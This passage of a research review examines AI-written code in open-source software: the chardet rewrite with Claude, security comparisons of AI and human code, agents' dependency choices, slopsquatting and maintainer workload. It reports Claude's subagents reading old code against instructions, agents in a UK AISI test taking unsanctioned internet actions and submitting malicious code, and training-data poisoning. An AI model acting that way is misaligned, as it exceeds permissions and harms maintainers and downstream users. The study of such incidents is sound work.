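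No study appears to follow AI-written packages from publication until other projects adopt them. The nearest is *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026), which uses dependents to measure how the impact of developers' work changes over their careers. Most of the works never gained any dependents, and the study detected no break after January 2023. But it compares periods without identifying which code AI wrote, and it includes only developers who were active both before and after that date, so it would miss a newcomer who used an agent to publish her first package.

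Evidence from finished applications suggests that publishing more software does not necessarily lead to more use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a moderate increase in new apps across four marketplaces but no increase in total usage. Packages could behave differently, because a small package can quickly gain thousands of transitive dependents when a popular library adopts it. Researchers could test this by comparing packages published in the same month, with and without clear signs of AI authorship, and recording which projects depend on each group a year or two later. Most packages from the 2026 surge are still too new for this test.

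## Cases of AI-written code in shared projects

Commit counts show that AI-written code is arriving in important packages, but not what happens to dependents afterwards. The Python library chardet has an unusually full record. In early 2026 its maintainer replaced all of its code with code written by Anthropic's Claude, and he later published the transcripts of his sessions.

### A rewrite in five days

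Computers store text as bytes, and the same byte can stand for different characters in different encodings. For example, the byte that means "é" in a common Western European encoding means "й" in a Cyrillic one. Many files don't record their encoding, so a program that opens them has to guess, and chardet makes that guess. If the guess is wrong, the program may show garbled text or fail to read the file.

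Dan Blanchard has maintained the Python library chardet in his spare time since 2012 and says it is downloaded more than 130 million times a month. He was unhappy that its LGPL licence had kept it out of Python's standard library and that its design had reached a limit. Version 6.0.0, released on 22 February 2026, was much more accurate than the previous version but ran at a fifth of the speed. He thought rewriting the library by hand would take months at best. With Claude it took five days, and version 7.0.0 came out on 2 March. About 4,000 lines of Python replaced some 10,600 ordinary lines and 282,800 generated by a program.

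Blanchard considered publishing the rewrite under a new name but kept the old one because some projects would never have switched. Under the old name, they would get the faster version automatically the next time they installed or updated the package. This is the second of the four routes described earlier, a new release under a name that people already trust. The release made code less than a week old available to everyone who used one of Python's most downloaded packages. Projects that required a version below 7 were unaffected, but a fresh installation with no upper limit could fetch 7.0.0 at once.

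### How Blanchard checked the code

Blanchard planned and tested chardet 7.0.0 rather than vibe coding it. He wrote a list of requirements and worked with Claude on a design document and a detailed plan, which started with the tests. He ran old versions of chardet in separate environments and compared their output with the new version's. He also measured accuracy on 2,179 files. According to chardet's *Changelog* (2026), 7.0.0 identified 96.8% of them correctly, 2.3 percentage points more than 6.0.0.

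Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a "clean room" implementation*, quotes Blanchard saying he "reviewed, tested, and iterated on every piece of the result using Claude". This wording does not make clear how much of the code Blanchard read himself and how much checking he left to the model. According to the changelog, he reviewed all the output and takes responsibility for it.

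He also kept the library's name because of how many people relied on it, so unlike the duration parser's author, he knew the stakes were high. He put real effort into checking, so any remaining faults did not come from mistaking an important package for a hobby project.

The transcripts show that Claude did not always follow its instructions. Blanchard had told it not to look at the old source code because he wanted the new version to be independent. On 27 February, after the detection code was finished, some of Claude's subagents (helper agents that it starts for parts of a task) read a 567-line file from version 6.0.0 while checking how some older options behaved. Blanchard writes that he should have set stricter limits but hadn't expected this. Someone who reviewed only the finished code would have had little chance of noticing that the subagents had read the old file.

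### What later releases fixed

Version 7.0.0 was supposed to be a drop-in replacement, meaning that dependents could switch to it without changing their own code. For some of them it wasn't. Over the next six weeks, chardet's releases fixed these problems, among others:

| Release | Date (2026) | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0.1 | 4 March | Mistook files containing Git hashes for an old encoding |
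| 7.1.0 | 11 March | Returned different names for encodings, lacked an old import path and took half a second to start |
| 7.3.0 | 24 March | The accuracy test treated two different encodings as the same |
| 7.4.0 | 26 March | Some of the test material was also in the training data |
| 7.4.1 | 7 April | Left a stray character at the start of some decoded text |
| 7.4.2 | 12 April | Crashed on about 2% of all possible two-byte inputs |

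The first of these had the most visible effect. A requirements file, a common kind of Python manifest, can specify an exact state of another project by its Git hash, a long string of letters and digits. When a hash followed a plus sign, chardet misidentified the file as UTF-7, an old encoding that uses the plus sign to introduce special characters. NewReleases' *pypi chardet 7.0.1*, a copy of the release notes, records that this broke tools like tox, which developers use to run tests in clean environments. Alex Rembish, a first-time contributor to chardet, reported the bug and supplied the fix. A week later Blanchard fixed a similar bug with text that contained "++" or a plus sign before a word.

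Much as with the comma bug, the library worked on the material its maintainer had thought to test but failed on an ordinary file that other people used. Chardet usually gets more than four million downloads a day, although many of those in the two days before the repair would have been of older versions.

The stray character was an invisible mark that often begins UTF-16 files and gives the order of their bytes. Version 7 returned an encoding name that made Python keep this mark as part of the text. The chardet changelog lists a fix for the same problem nine years earlier, in version 3.0.0, contributed by Sebastian Noack in April 2017. Old code contains many small repairs of this kind, and a rewrite from scratch can lose any repair that has no test. Blanchard's next release added tests that, according to the changelog, would have caught the fault.

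chardet detects a text's character encoding partly with statistical models trained on sample text. Until version 7.4.0, some articles in its accuracy test were also in the training text. Models usually do better on text they were trained on, so the earlier scores may have been too high. The score rose from 98.6% to 99.3% in 7.4.0, but that release also changed the training and scoring methods, so the two scores don't show how much difference the overlap had made.

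Measured accuracy also depends on the choice of test files. The release figures for 7.0.0 imply that 6.0.0 was about 94.5% accurate. Blanchard's later account gives 88% for the same version, and PyPI's *chardet* page, which uses 3,138 files, gives 84.4%.

None of this proves that a person would have done better. Version 3.0.0, which people wrote in 2017, needed a fix for a crash on the day it came out and three more releases by June, one of which fixed another crash. Version 6.0.0, mostly Blanchard's own work, set its version number incorrectly and needed a correction the same day.

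The rewrite also brought large gains. On the current test files, version 7.7.0 gets 99.7% right and runs 359 times as fast as 6.0.0. A hospital importing decades of patient letters in mixed encodings would probably be much better off with it, even with the early bugs. But these are average gains, and a developer whose requirements file had always been read correctly gained no accuracy and lost a working test tool.

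The harder problem for dependents is the number of releases. Chardet had four releases in the more than eight years between June 2017 and version 6.0.0. It then had eight in the six weeks from 2 March to 12 April, the first of which replaced the whole library. An adopter who read every update before installing it would have gone from about one review every two years to more than one a week.

Reading the code would not have been enough either, because chardet's main statistical models are files of numbers, which a reader can't judge line by line and has to check with tests. NewReleases' *pypi chardet 7.6.0* reports that a later release retrained all of them.

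### How dependents responded

Some dependents made the switch easier. requests, a popular Python library for fetching data from the web, prints a warning when it finds an unrecognised version of chardet. According to McGregor (2026), an older release of requests warned about chardet 6.0 and above only because those versions did not exist when it was released. On the day he released 7.0.0, Blanchard wrote a patch that raised the limit to 8, with Claude named as co-author, and the maintainers of requests merged it. McGregor later submitted the same patch to OpenEmbedded Core, a collection of build instructions for running Linux on devices such as routers.

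The patch changed one line and affected only a warning, but it removed that warning for every later version 7 release, including those not yet written. The changed line was also AI-assisted, so one maintainer's work with Claude had entered two widely used packages, chardet and requests.

Cookiecutter, by contrast, stopped using chardet. The tool creates software projects from templates, and it had used chardet through binaryornot, a small package that tells text files from other kinds. Feldroy writes in *Cookiecutter, Chardet, and the Cascade* that the AI-assisted rewrite looked very promising and that she was eager to try it, but she removed chardet because of a dispute about its licence.

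Blanchard had released version 7.0.0 under the MIT licence, which has far fewer conditions than the LGPL. Mark Pilgrim, who created chardet in 2006, objected on 4 March that Blanchard had no right to change the licence, because Blanchard knew the old code too well for the rewrite to count as independent. If Pilgrim was right, projects that depended on chardet could not rely on the new version's MIT licence. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the current LGPL, later said he saw no basis for concluding that 7.0.0 had to stay under it. Feldroy saw valid arguments on both sides, and she didn't want her users to have to worry about the question.

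Dropping chardet also created work for Feldroy. She replaced it with a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests that she generated with a machine-learning library. Its first release made mistakes, so she added checks on file extensions and on the opening bytes of files. She still wanted to improve the classifier before letting Cookiecutter use the new version. The one quick release she had planned became four, and the work took over her week.

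Feldroy's experience partly fits Fritz and colleagues' argument for replacing dependencies with one's own code. Cookiecutter no longer inherits chardet's faults, but binaryornot now has new ones, in a field where Feldroy says she is not yet an expert.

### Who could tell that Claude wrote it

Blanchard has been much more open than most developers, publishing the design documents, every session and a list of each time Claude read old code. Even so, maintainers of dependent projects could easily have missed Claude's part in the rewrite at first. The release note that Willison quotes describes a ground-up rewrite that is "way faster and more accurate" and doesn't mention Claude. Within two days, Blanchard explained how he had used Claude, but he did so in a reply to Pilgrim's complaint, where few of those maintainers would have looked.

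Chardet's changelog took longer to credit Claude. As of 24 March, it credited the changes in version 7.3.0 to Blanchard alone. The 26 March edition labels the same entries "via Claude". The current changelog also applies that label to version 7.0.0, so someone reading it today could wrongly assume the label had been there from the start.

Git's records attribute all 3,931 lines of chardet 7.0.0 to Blanchard, so a study that looked only at authors' names would classify the entire library as human-written. The provenance record for version 7.7.0 doesn't cover authorship. A hospital supplier that received chardet through another package would have had to look for that information separately.

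### An agent that submitted malicious code

The person directing the AI in the chardet case wanted the library to work, but in a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project without being asked to. According to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models, and agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of those runs. The malicious submission was the most serious case. A human maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

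The test conditions were unusual because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the ten runs involved its model Claude Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated repeat of the exercise, in which the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. Tests of other companies' models gave similar results. In a follow-up post, the institute says it has since improved its security and monitoring (AISI, 2026).

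The maintainer's refusal is the best evidence in either case for having a person read incoming changes, though the institute warns that the margin was sometimes narrow and depended on people being vigilant. But refusing a suspicious change from a stranger is a different task from finding an honest mistake in commissioned code. Blanchard had good reason to trust the code's purpose, and a misread plus sign would not have looked malicious.

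### Cases that leave no record

These two cases are known partly because the people involved published so much. chardet also drew attention because of a licensing dispute unrelated to its bugs. If another maintainer quietly replaced a library with AI-written code and nobody objected, there might be no transcripts, no label and no reason for anyone to investigate. The known cases can't show how common such rewrites are or how often they go wrong.

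Both cases also leave out the situation that most worries critics of reviewing by stakes, in which a weekend project that nobody read later becomes part of something critical, as the duration parser did. chardet was already important when Claude rewrote it, and its maintainer took care. In the test, the malicious code never got into the project. We also can't tell from the chardet record whether AI made the library less reliable than it would otherwise have been, because Blanchard never wrote the version that would have taken him months.

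## Comparisons of AI and human code and dependency choices

Researchers can't tell from one library whether AI authorship makes faults more likely, so they compare thousands of AI-written changes with thousands of human ones. Their results conflict. They have also studied whether models repeat one another's mistakes and which packages agents choose to depend on. Both questions matter for shared code even if AI-written code is, on average, as good as human code.

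### Which flaws turn up in AI-written code

Most of these studies sort security flaws by the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that numbers each type of flaw. In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined changes made between 2022 and mid-2025 to the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories, along with more than 7,000 changes linked to published vulnerabilities. The researchers, from Peking University and the technology company Tencent, used a classifier to label each file as AI-written or human-written.

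The classifier labelled 38.6% of documentation files as AI-written, 34.5% of files containing a program's core logic, 22.3% of tests and 9.7% of configuration and data files. By these figures, AI code is more common in core logic than in tests, although the paper's abstract names tests as a place where it concentrates. AI's share was higher in smaller projects. The ten repositories with the highest share averaged about 2,700 files, compared with about 15,400 for the ten with the lowest.

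AI accounted for less than a quarter of the vulnerabilities overall, but a much larger share of two types. It accounted for 50.7% of the samples with CWE-1236, in which a program exports text to a spreadsheet without disabling anything the spreadsheet would run as a formula, and 43.1% of those with CWE-916, in which a program stores passwords in a way that lets a thief guess them too quickly. The AI-written vulnerabilities were about as severe as the human-written ones, though attackers could exploit a slightly larger share of them over a network (86.8% against 80.8%).

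These results depend on a classifier that was right only 71.8% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of AI and human files. Judging by its scores, it labelled about 29% of the human files as AI-written, so it could report an AI share of 29% for a project with no AI code. The reported share for Java was 25.4%, which is less than false positives alone would produce at that rate. The classifier also attributed at least 60% of contributions to AI throughout 2022, although ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November that year. Wang and colleagues tuned and tested it on human code from 2008 to 2010, so its error rate on modern human code is unknown from this test.

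Random classifier errors would blur the differences between flaw types, so they don't easily explain why two types stand out. Errors that depend on coding style might explain it. Code that exports a spreadsheet or stores a password is often short and conventional, and a classifier that associates predictable code with AI could flag it as AI-written even when a person wrote it.

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) avoided this problem by using pull requests with known authors. The study covers 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents and 4,027 from people working in repositories that the agents also contributed to. In the 8,933 pull requests that added Python, JavaScript or TypeScript code, Kraishan searched the new lines for text patterns that suggest any of eight flaw types.

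At least one suspicious pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. No flaw type was significantly more common in agent code, and two were less common: passwords or keys written into the source (0.9% against 2.2%) and commands that run a piece of text as code (0.2% against 0.8%). Within 90 days, projects had reverted 6.1% of the merged pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, 14.5% of those from the agent Devin, and 11.5% of the human ones. Claude Code's pull requests had the highest rate of suspicious patterns, at 9.5%, but they were also about eight times as large as the others.

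The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Kraishan's eight types don't include CWE-1236 or CWE-916, so the search could not have found either of Wang and colleagues' main examples. The nearest type, weak cryptography, was more common in agent code, but there were too few cases for the difference to be significant.

The studies also sampled different things. Wang and colleagues started with known vulnerabilities and asked who wrote them, so the answer depends on how much code of that kind AI writes. If AI wrote half of all spreadsheet exports and made the same mistake as often as people did, half of the flawed exports would be AI-written. Kraishan started with code changes and asked how many contained a flaw, which is closer to what a maintainer wants to know. But people may have given agents the easier tasks, and matching a text pattern doesn't prove that anyone could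 exploit the code.

The results may also differ partly because the studies cover different model generations. Much of Wang and colleagues' period predates coding agents, while Kraishan's data runs from December 2024 to July 2025. Kraishan's study is the better guide to the average risk because its labels are much more reliable. The over-represented types in *AI Code in the Wild* are worth checking again with code whose authorship is known.

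### Raw output and code that people have kept

AI generally does worse in laboratory comparisons than in real projects. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) took 787,562 human-written functions from GitHub and had three models each write a version from the function's description. They ran the same security scanner on every version and counted the functions with at least one finding.

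| Language | Human | OpenAI models | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

The AI functions were only about half as long as the human ones, so the gap per line in Python and Java is wider than the table shows. Improta and colleagues think they were shorter because they left out error handling, unusual cases and input checks. The comma bug in the duration parser is a fault of this kind. In C, the models produced fewer high-severity memory errors than people did.

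Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, looked instead at code that developers had kept. They found files and functions with comments crediting an AI tool, and matched them with code of similar size written in the same repositories before AI use began there. The scanner CodeQL raised 10.04 alerts per thousand lines of AI code and 13.56 per thousand lines of human code. The rates of high-risk alerts were about equal, at 0.51 and 0.52.

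Their high-risk results, in which AI code did better than human code in Java and Python and worse in C, are nearly the reverse of Improta and colleagues'. The two teams used different scanners, which could explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that Improta and colleagues tested whatever the model produced, while the developers in the other study had chosen, edited and sometimes rejected the AI's output. Developers who credit AI in a comment may also be more careful than those who don't.

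Data on later bugs agree with the scanner results. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people, all in popular Python projects, and traced each bug fix back to the change that introduced the faulty lines. The agents' pull requests introduced bugs about as often as the human ones, or slightly less often. Mao and colleagues found that AI-assisted changes needed little extra work in the first week, but over 90 days they needed more follow-up edits and slightly more fixes than human changes did.

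These reassuring results apply to code that people decided to keep, usually after some review. Under the advice to match review to the stakes, low-stakes code can skip review. A vibe-coded weekend package may therefore be closer to the raw output in the table than to the code in the field studies.

Better models may have narrowed the gap, but the evidence is limited. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites tests in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security checks, and newer and larger models did no better. Improta and colleagues also tried a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks, and the scanner found security problems in about a third of its answers. They chose tasks especially likely to produce flaws, so the rate in ordinary work should be much lower. None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026, and an agent can now test and scan its own code before anyone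 sees it. For now, AI code that a developer has accepted seems about as safe as human code, but the safety of unread AI code is much less certain.

### The same mistake in unrelated projects

Even if models make no more mistakes than people, they could make the same mistakes in more places. Wang and colleagues report that near-identical insecure templates recur in unrelated projects, and suggest that shared models spread them. They don't say how many they found, and the classifier's errors affect this claim as well.

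Dependency graphs do not show this route, because the projects share a model, not a package. A scanner that looks up package names and versions in a vulnerability database would also miss the flaw, since a function written directly into a project has no package name or version of its own.

AI code may repeat less text than human code but more logic. Mao and colleagues found that 13.2% of the AI code duplicated text from another file, compared with 26.6% of the human code. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, compared what functions do instead of how they are worded. They scored each pull request to one busy Python project by how closely any new function resembled an existing one, and the average was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people. One possible explanation is that people copy and paste while agents write the same logic again in different words. If so, a search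 for identical text would miss many of the agents' copies.

Several studies suggest that the problem extends across companies' models. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes a test in which three models wrote automation scripts from identical prompts. Only three of the vulnerabilities found were unique to one model. For example, every script that watched a folder for changes had a flaw that could give access to files outside that folder. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, which made broadly the same errors at similar rates.

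More capable models may not remove the overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Agreement was higher between accurate models and between models from the same developer. If the same is true of code, better models could make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes could be more alike. A second model would also be less useful as a reviewer, because it might miss the faults that the first one tends to write.

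Some evidence points the other way. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) found that the types of error varied between models and programming languages, although every model made simple mistakes such as forgetting an import. Such mistakes usually appear the first time the program runs, so they are unlikely to spread far.

People also share mistakes, because they learn from the same tutorials and copy the same answers, and models learned many of their insecure patterns from the code those people wrote. To show that AI adds to the problem, a study would have to compare the faults shared by pairs of AI-written programs with those shared by pairs of human-written ones, and none of these studies did. The closest result is from Improta and colleagues, who found that models from different companies write code that is statistically more similar to each other's than to human code, but that comparison measured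 style rather than faults.

A shared model could also spread flaws that somebody planted. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites research showing that attackers could, at modest cost, poison web data used to train models. They would not need a maintainer's account, and there would be no suspicious release for a registry to remove.

### Which packages agents choose

Agents also affect the risk through the packages they add and update. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) analysed 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests to 2,807 popular repositories. For each package added or updated, they checked whether the chosen version had a vulnerability that was already public at the time.

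| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 6,618 |
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Known-vulnerable versions chosen | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Changes that removed a known vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |

Agents were about one and a half times as likely as people to pick a known-vulnerable version. A fixed version already existed in 87% of the agents' cases. In 37% of them, switching to it meant moving to a new major version, which may break existing code, compared with 13% of the human cases. These results would make sense if models often recalled old version numbers from their training data without looking up the latest release, though Singla and colleagues didn't test that explanation. Agents could avoid most of these choices by checking a vulnerability database first.

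The comparison looks different per pull request. People added or updated about six dependencies in each one, and agents only about one. For every hundred pull requests, people therefore chose about ten known-vulnerable versions and agents about three, but people also removed about 30 vulnerabilities and agents only two or three. The human sample may just have included more maintenance work. But if agents take over most development and nobody asks them to update old packages, known flaws will stay in the dependency graph longer.

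*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) suggests that agents add very few packages. Of the 26,760 agent pull requests studied, 29.5% imported a library but only 1.3% added a new dependency. The packages that agents added most often were largely testing and development tools, which dependents normally don't install. Agents specified a version for 75% of the new dependencies.

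Both studies use the same collection of pull requests, but Twist and Zhang found 2,128 new dependencies, while Singla and colleagues' percentages imply about 24,000. Singla and colleagues covered seven registries and Twist and Zhang four languages, but that difference seems too small to explain the elevenfold gap. Twist and Zhang's figure for JavaScript and TypeScript looks especially low, at nine pull requests out of 7,480. Both teams extracted the dependencies with text patterns, so checking a sample of the same pull requests by hand could show which count is more accurate.

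The forecast for the shared graph depends heavily on which count is used. On Twist and Zhang's figures, a thousand agent pull requests add about 80 dependencies, of which about two would be known-vulnerable at the rate Singla and colleagues found. On Singla and colleagues' count, they add about 710, of which about 18 would be vulnerable. Each vulnerable dependency matters more if the project that adds it is itself a widely used package, though the Java call-graph study suggests that most dependents would never call the faulty function.

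### Writing a function instead of installing a package

If agents add few packages, one reason may be that they write the code themselves. *Software Supply Chains are Dead* (2026) describes a team that needed to convert mathematical formulas from one file format to another. To use an existing converter, the team would have had to vet it, check its licence and add Java's runtime to its systems, so it asked Claude to write a new library. After an hour, the team had 1,400 lines of code and 1,500 lines of tests, and the library worked first time on the team's examples.

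In *Agentic Dependency Transformations*, Kitada, Higo and Kula (2026) studied this practice, which they call local reimplementation, using Flask, a popular Python web framework. They conclude that such replacements need independent tests and explicit rules about which behaviour to preserve. The chardet rewrite shows why, since it lost a small fix from 2017 that had no test.

Small utilities are the easiest packages to replace in this way, and they are also the most likely to have begun as hobby projects. In the running example, the calendar library's author could ask an agent to write a duration parser instead of installing the one from the kitchen timer. The hobby code would then never reach the hospital, and its author's judgement that the stakes were low would be correct.

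Whether the hospital is safer depends on the kind of failure. Suppose a thousand projects need a duration parser. If they all install one package with the comma bug, they all have the bug, but one release can fix it for everyone who accepts updates. If each instead asks the same model for a parser, and one answer in five has the bug, only about 200 projects have it, but each has to find and fix its own copy. Writing code in place could therefore produce fewer faulty programs but leave some of them faulty for much longer.

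Local code has a clearer advantage against hostile releases, because an attacker cannot change it by stealing a package maintainer's npm account. This is a good reason to replace a tiny package with a few easily tested lines, but not to replace a cryptography library, where mistakes are hard to notice and specialists have spent years finding them. Singla and colleagues propose a benchmark that would mark it as unsafe for an agent to write its own cryptography when a suitable library exists.

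Little evidence so far suggests that AI is shrinking the dependency graph as a whole. Singla and colleagues found that agents added about three dependencies for every two they removed. The rapid growth in new packages also suggests a larger registry. Projects could still have fewer links each if most new packages never gain dependents, but no study here measures both package growth and links per project. Fritz and colleagues predict that AI-assisted coding will reduce systemic risk, which remains plausible for small packages as long as models don't repeat their mistakes too often.

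### Package names that models invent

Install instructions from AI models sometimes include packages that don't exist. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails and does no harm. But anyone with an email address can register an unused name on npm or PyPI, so an attacker can prompt models for code, collect the nonexistent package names from the output and publish malware under them. The next developer or agent to follow the same instructions installs the malware. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

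Spracklen and colleagues produced the standard measurements of how often models generate names of packages that don't exist. They tested 16 models released by mid-2024 and found that 5.2% of the package names generated by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Across 576,000 pieces of code, the models generated 205,474 different nonexistent names.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries that November.

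| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Share of responses with an invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

DeepSeek's open model now matches its commercial competitors, but the best result is still 3.6%, the same as in 2024. GPT-5.4-mini's share of responses is low partly because it gave no usable code for nearly a third of the prompts. Every model did worse with Python names than with JavaScript names.

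These invented names are also the best available measurement of a mistake that models share. Of the 2,282 names, 104 were invented by all five models. Those 104 made up less than 5% of the names but about 42% of all mentions of invented names, so the names that models suggest most often tend to be the ones they share. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of four companies' models at once. Churilov suggests that the models may have learned the names from the same informal references in tutorials, or may extend real naming conventions too far. About half of the 104 differ from a real package's name by a single character.

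Attackers don't yet seem to be exploiting these names on a large scale. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names (1.1%). At least one of the new packages contained malware, which npm removed. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or to developers who chose the same name by chance. Churilov's list of shared names was also public by accident for most of that time, but the names on it were registered no more often than the rest. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware. Churilov estimates that a similar search for names would cost about $1,160, so the low registration rate could rise quickly.

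The experiment tested models without tools. A coding agent that tries to install a package under an invented name gets an error and can look for the real package, so most of these mistakes should be harmless. The mistake becomes dangerous once an attacker has registered the name, because the installation succeeds and the agent has less reason to check. If the agent is working on a widely used library, the attacker's package can become a transitive dependency of everything that relies on that library, as flatmap-stream did through event-stream.

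## What AI contributions do to maintainers and review

An invented package name or the comma bug does no harm downstream if a maintainer notices it in a pull request and refuses to merge. One careful reviewer can protect every dependent before the merge, but after the release each adopter has to find the fault separately.

AI has made changes much easier to write, but a person still needs about as long to read one. Suppose the duration parser's author has two hours a week to review other people's pull requests and each takes half an hour, so she can review four. If ten arrive, she can leave six waiting, reject some without reading them, or spend twelve minutes on each. Waiting and rejection mostly hurt contributors, though the package may lose some good changes. Hurried reviews put the hospital at risk, and it can't tell that she hurried.

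GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* reports that merged pull requests rose from about 25 million a month in January 2023 to more than 90 million by June 2026. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March and more than 40% in September. The number of these drafts rose about sixfold, which implies that the total number of pull requests more than doubled in six months. These figures cover all of GitHub, including many projects where the person directing the agent also accepts the result.

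### What maintainers describe

In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected maintainers' accounts of this pressure, looked for its effects in project data, and asked what projects were doing about it. "Slop" means low-quality AI output, and a DDoS attack floods a website with more requests than it can answer.

The accounts came from 12 blog posts, 24 Reddit threads and 13 threads on a mailing list for open-source mentors. The researchers sorted passages from them into six themes. The most common was volume (77 passages), followed by poor quality (35), projects closing channels or restricting newcomers (33), and people who submit once and disappear (22). Exhaustion and incentives, such as bounties or the wish to fill a GitHub profile before a job search, had 19 passages each.

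One mentor described someone who opened a nonsensical AI-written issue, then an AI-written pull request whose supposed fix was to delete large blocks of working code. Another received AI-made screenshots of an interface that didn't exist. A third complaint was that AI smooths over the mistakes in a newcomer's patch. Those mistakes used to show the reviewer what the newcomer had misunderstood and hint at which parts to read twice.

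These accounts don't show how common the problem is. The researchers found the blog posts and Reddit threads by searching for terms such as "low-quality contributions", so the sample favours complaints. They used the accounts to form hypotheses, then tested those on repository data.

### Pull requests and issues in 294 projects

Afroz and colleagues selected 294 active projects with at least 5,000 GitHub stars from a directory of projects that invite newcomers. They collected 1,224,374 pull requests and 822,133 issues (bug reports and requests) from 2023 to 2025, leaving out accounts marked as bots. Using a statistical model, they estimated the usual weekly level and variation from 2023 and 2024 and projected them into 2025. They treated the difference between the projected and actual figures as the possible effect of AI.

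| 2025 compared with the projection | Everyone | Repeat contributors | One-time contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests opened | +6.80% | +6.91% | +5.84% |
| Share of pull requests merged | −1.06% | −3.45% | −18.18% |
| Issues opened | −8.12% | −12.40% | +4.00% (not significant) |
| Share of issues completed | −3.40% | −8.09% | −10.30% |

The 18.18% fall is relative. Maintainers merged roughly 40% of one-time contributors' pull requests instead of the expected roughly 50%, a difference of about nine percentage points.

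One-time contributors, however, opened only about 25 of the roughly 520 additional pull requests a week, or roughly one more per project every three months. Repeat contributors opened nearly all the rest. In Kibana, a data-analysis tool from the company Elastic, weekly pull requests rose by 181 between 2024 and 2025, equal to about a third of the estimated excess for all 294 projects. Some of this growth may come from regular developers who work faster with AI, which is not what the mentors were complaining about. By these estimates, maintainers merged about 6% more pull requests overall than projected, but about 13% fewer from one-time contributors.

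### Whether AI caused the change

The comparison can't isolate AI's effect, because anything else that changed in 2025 could also contribute to the gap. Afroz and colleagues name platform growth and shifts in who takes part as other possible explanations, and they had no data on which contributors used AI. They also ran a placebo test, repeating the analysis as if the change had come in January 2024. It showed no significant effect for pull requests, which is reassuring, but a significant one for issues. Issue numbers were therefore already departing from their trend before 2025, so the lower half of the table is weak evidence about AI.

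A lower merge rate also has several possible causes. The submissions may have been worse, or maintainers may have become stricter. One maintainer told the researchers that their project closes pull requests that look AI-generated. Such a project could reject a newcomer's change in 2025 even if it was as good as one it accepted in 2024. Maintainers had also had less time to merge the newest pull requests before the researchers collected the data.

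The effect sizes are also uncertain. The overall merge rate fell by 1.06%, which is less than the fall in either group. A shift towards the group with the higher merge rate could explain this, but the mix of pull requests barely changed. The model projected each column separately, so the columns need not add up, and the mismatch suggests that the exact figures depend on modelling choices. Still, the drop for one-time contributors is large and fits what maintainers describe, and AI probably explains a good part of it. A stronger test would compare newcomers' pull requests with and without signs of AI in the same project and month.

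For dependents, the more important limit is that a merge rate shows how often maintainers refused changes, but not how many faults they missed. If the parser's author started spending only twelve minutes on each change, her merge rate might even rise. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared bugs in merged pull requests but didn't measure how busy the reviewers were, and nobody seems to have tested whether overloaded maintainers miss more faults.

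### How projects have responded

curl is a widely used tool for transferring data over networks. From April 2019, it paid people who reported security flaws, which produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost more than $100,000. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, announced on 26 January 2026 that payments would end on 31 January. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), he writes that more than 15% of reports used to describe real vulnerabilities, but fewer than 5% had done so since the start of 2025. Disproving the others took time and wore the team down. He hoped that without a reward people would have less reason to make up flaws.

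Stenberg blames AI only in part. He thinks human reporters have also become worse, and he accepts that researchers may have found the easy flaws in the first five years, which would lower the rate in any case. He suspects the money was a large part of the problem. But other open-source programmes that paid for reports, such as Ruby's and Rails', saw no meaningful increase, so payment can't be the whole explanation. Stenberg says it is still unclear why curl suffered more.

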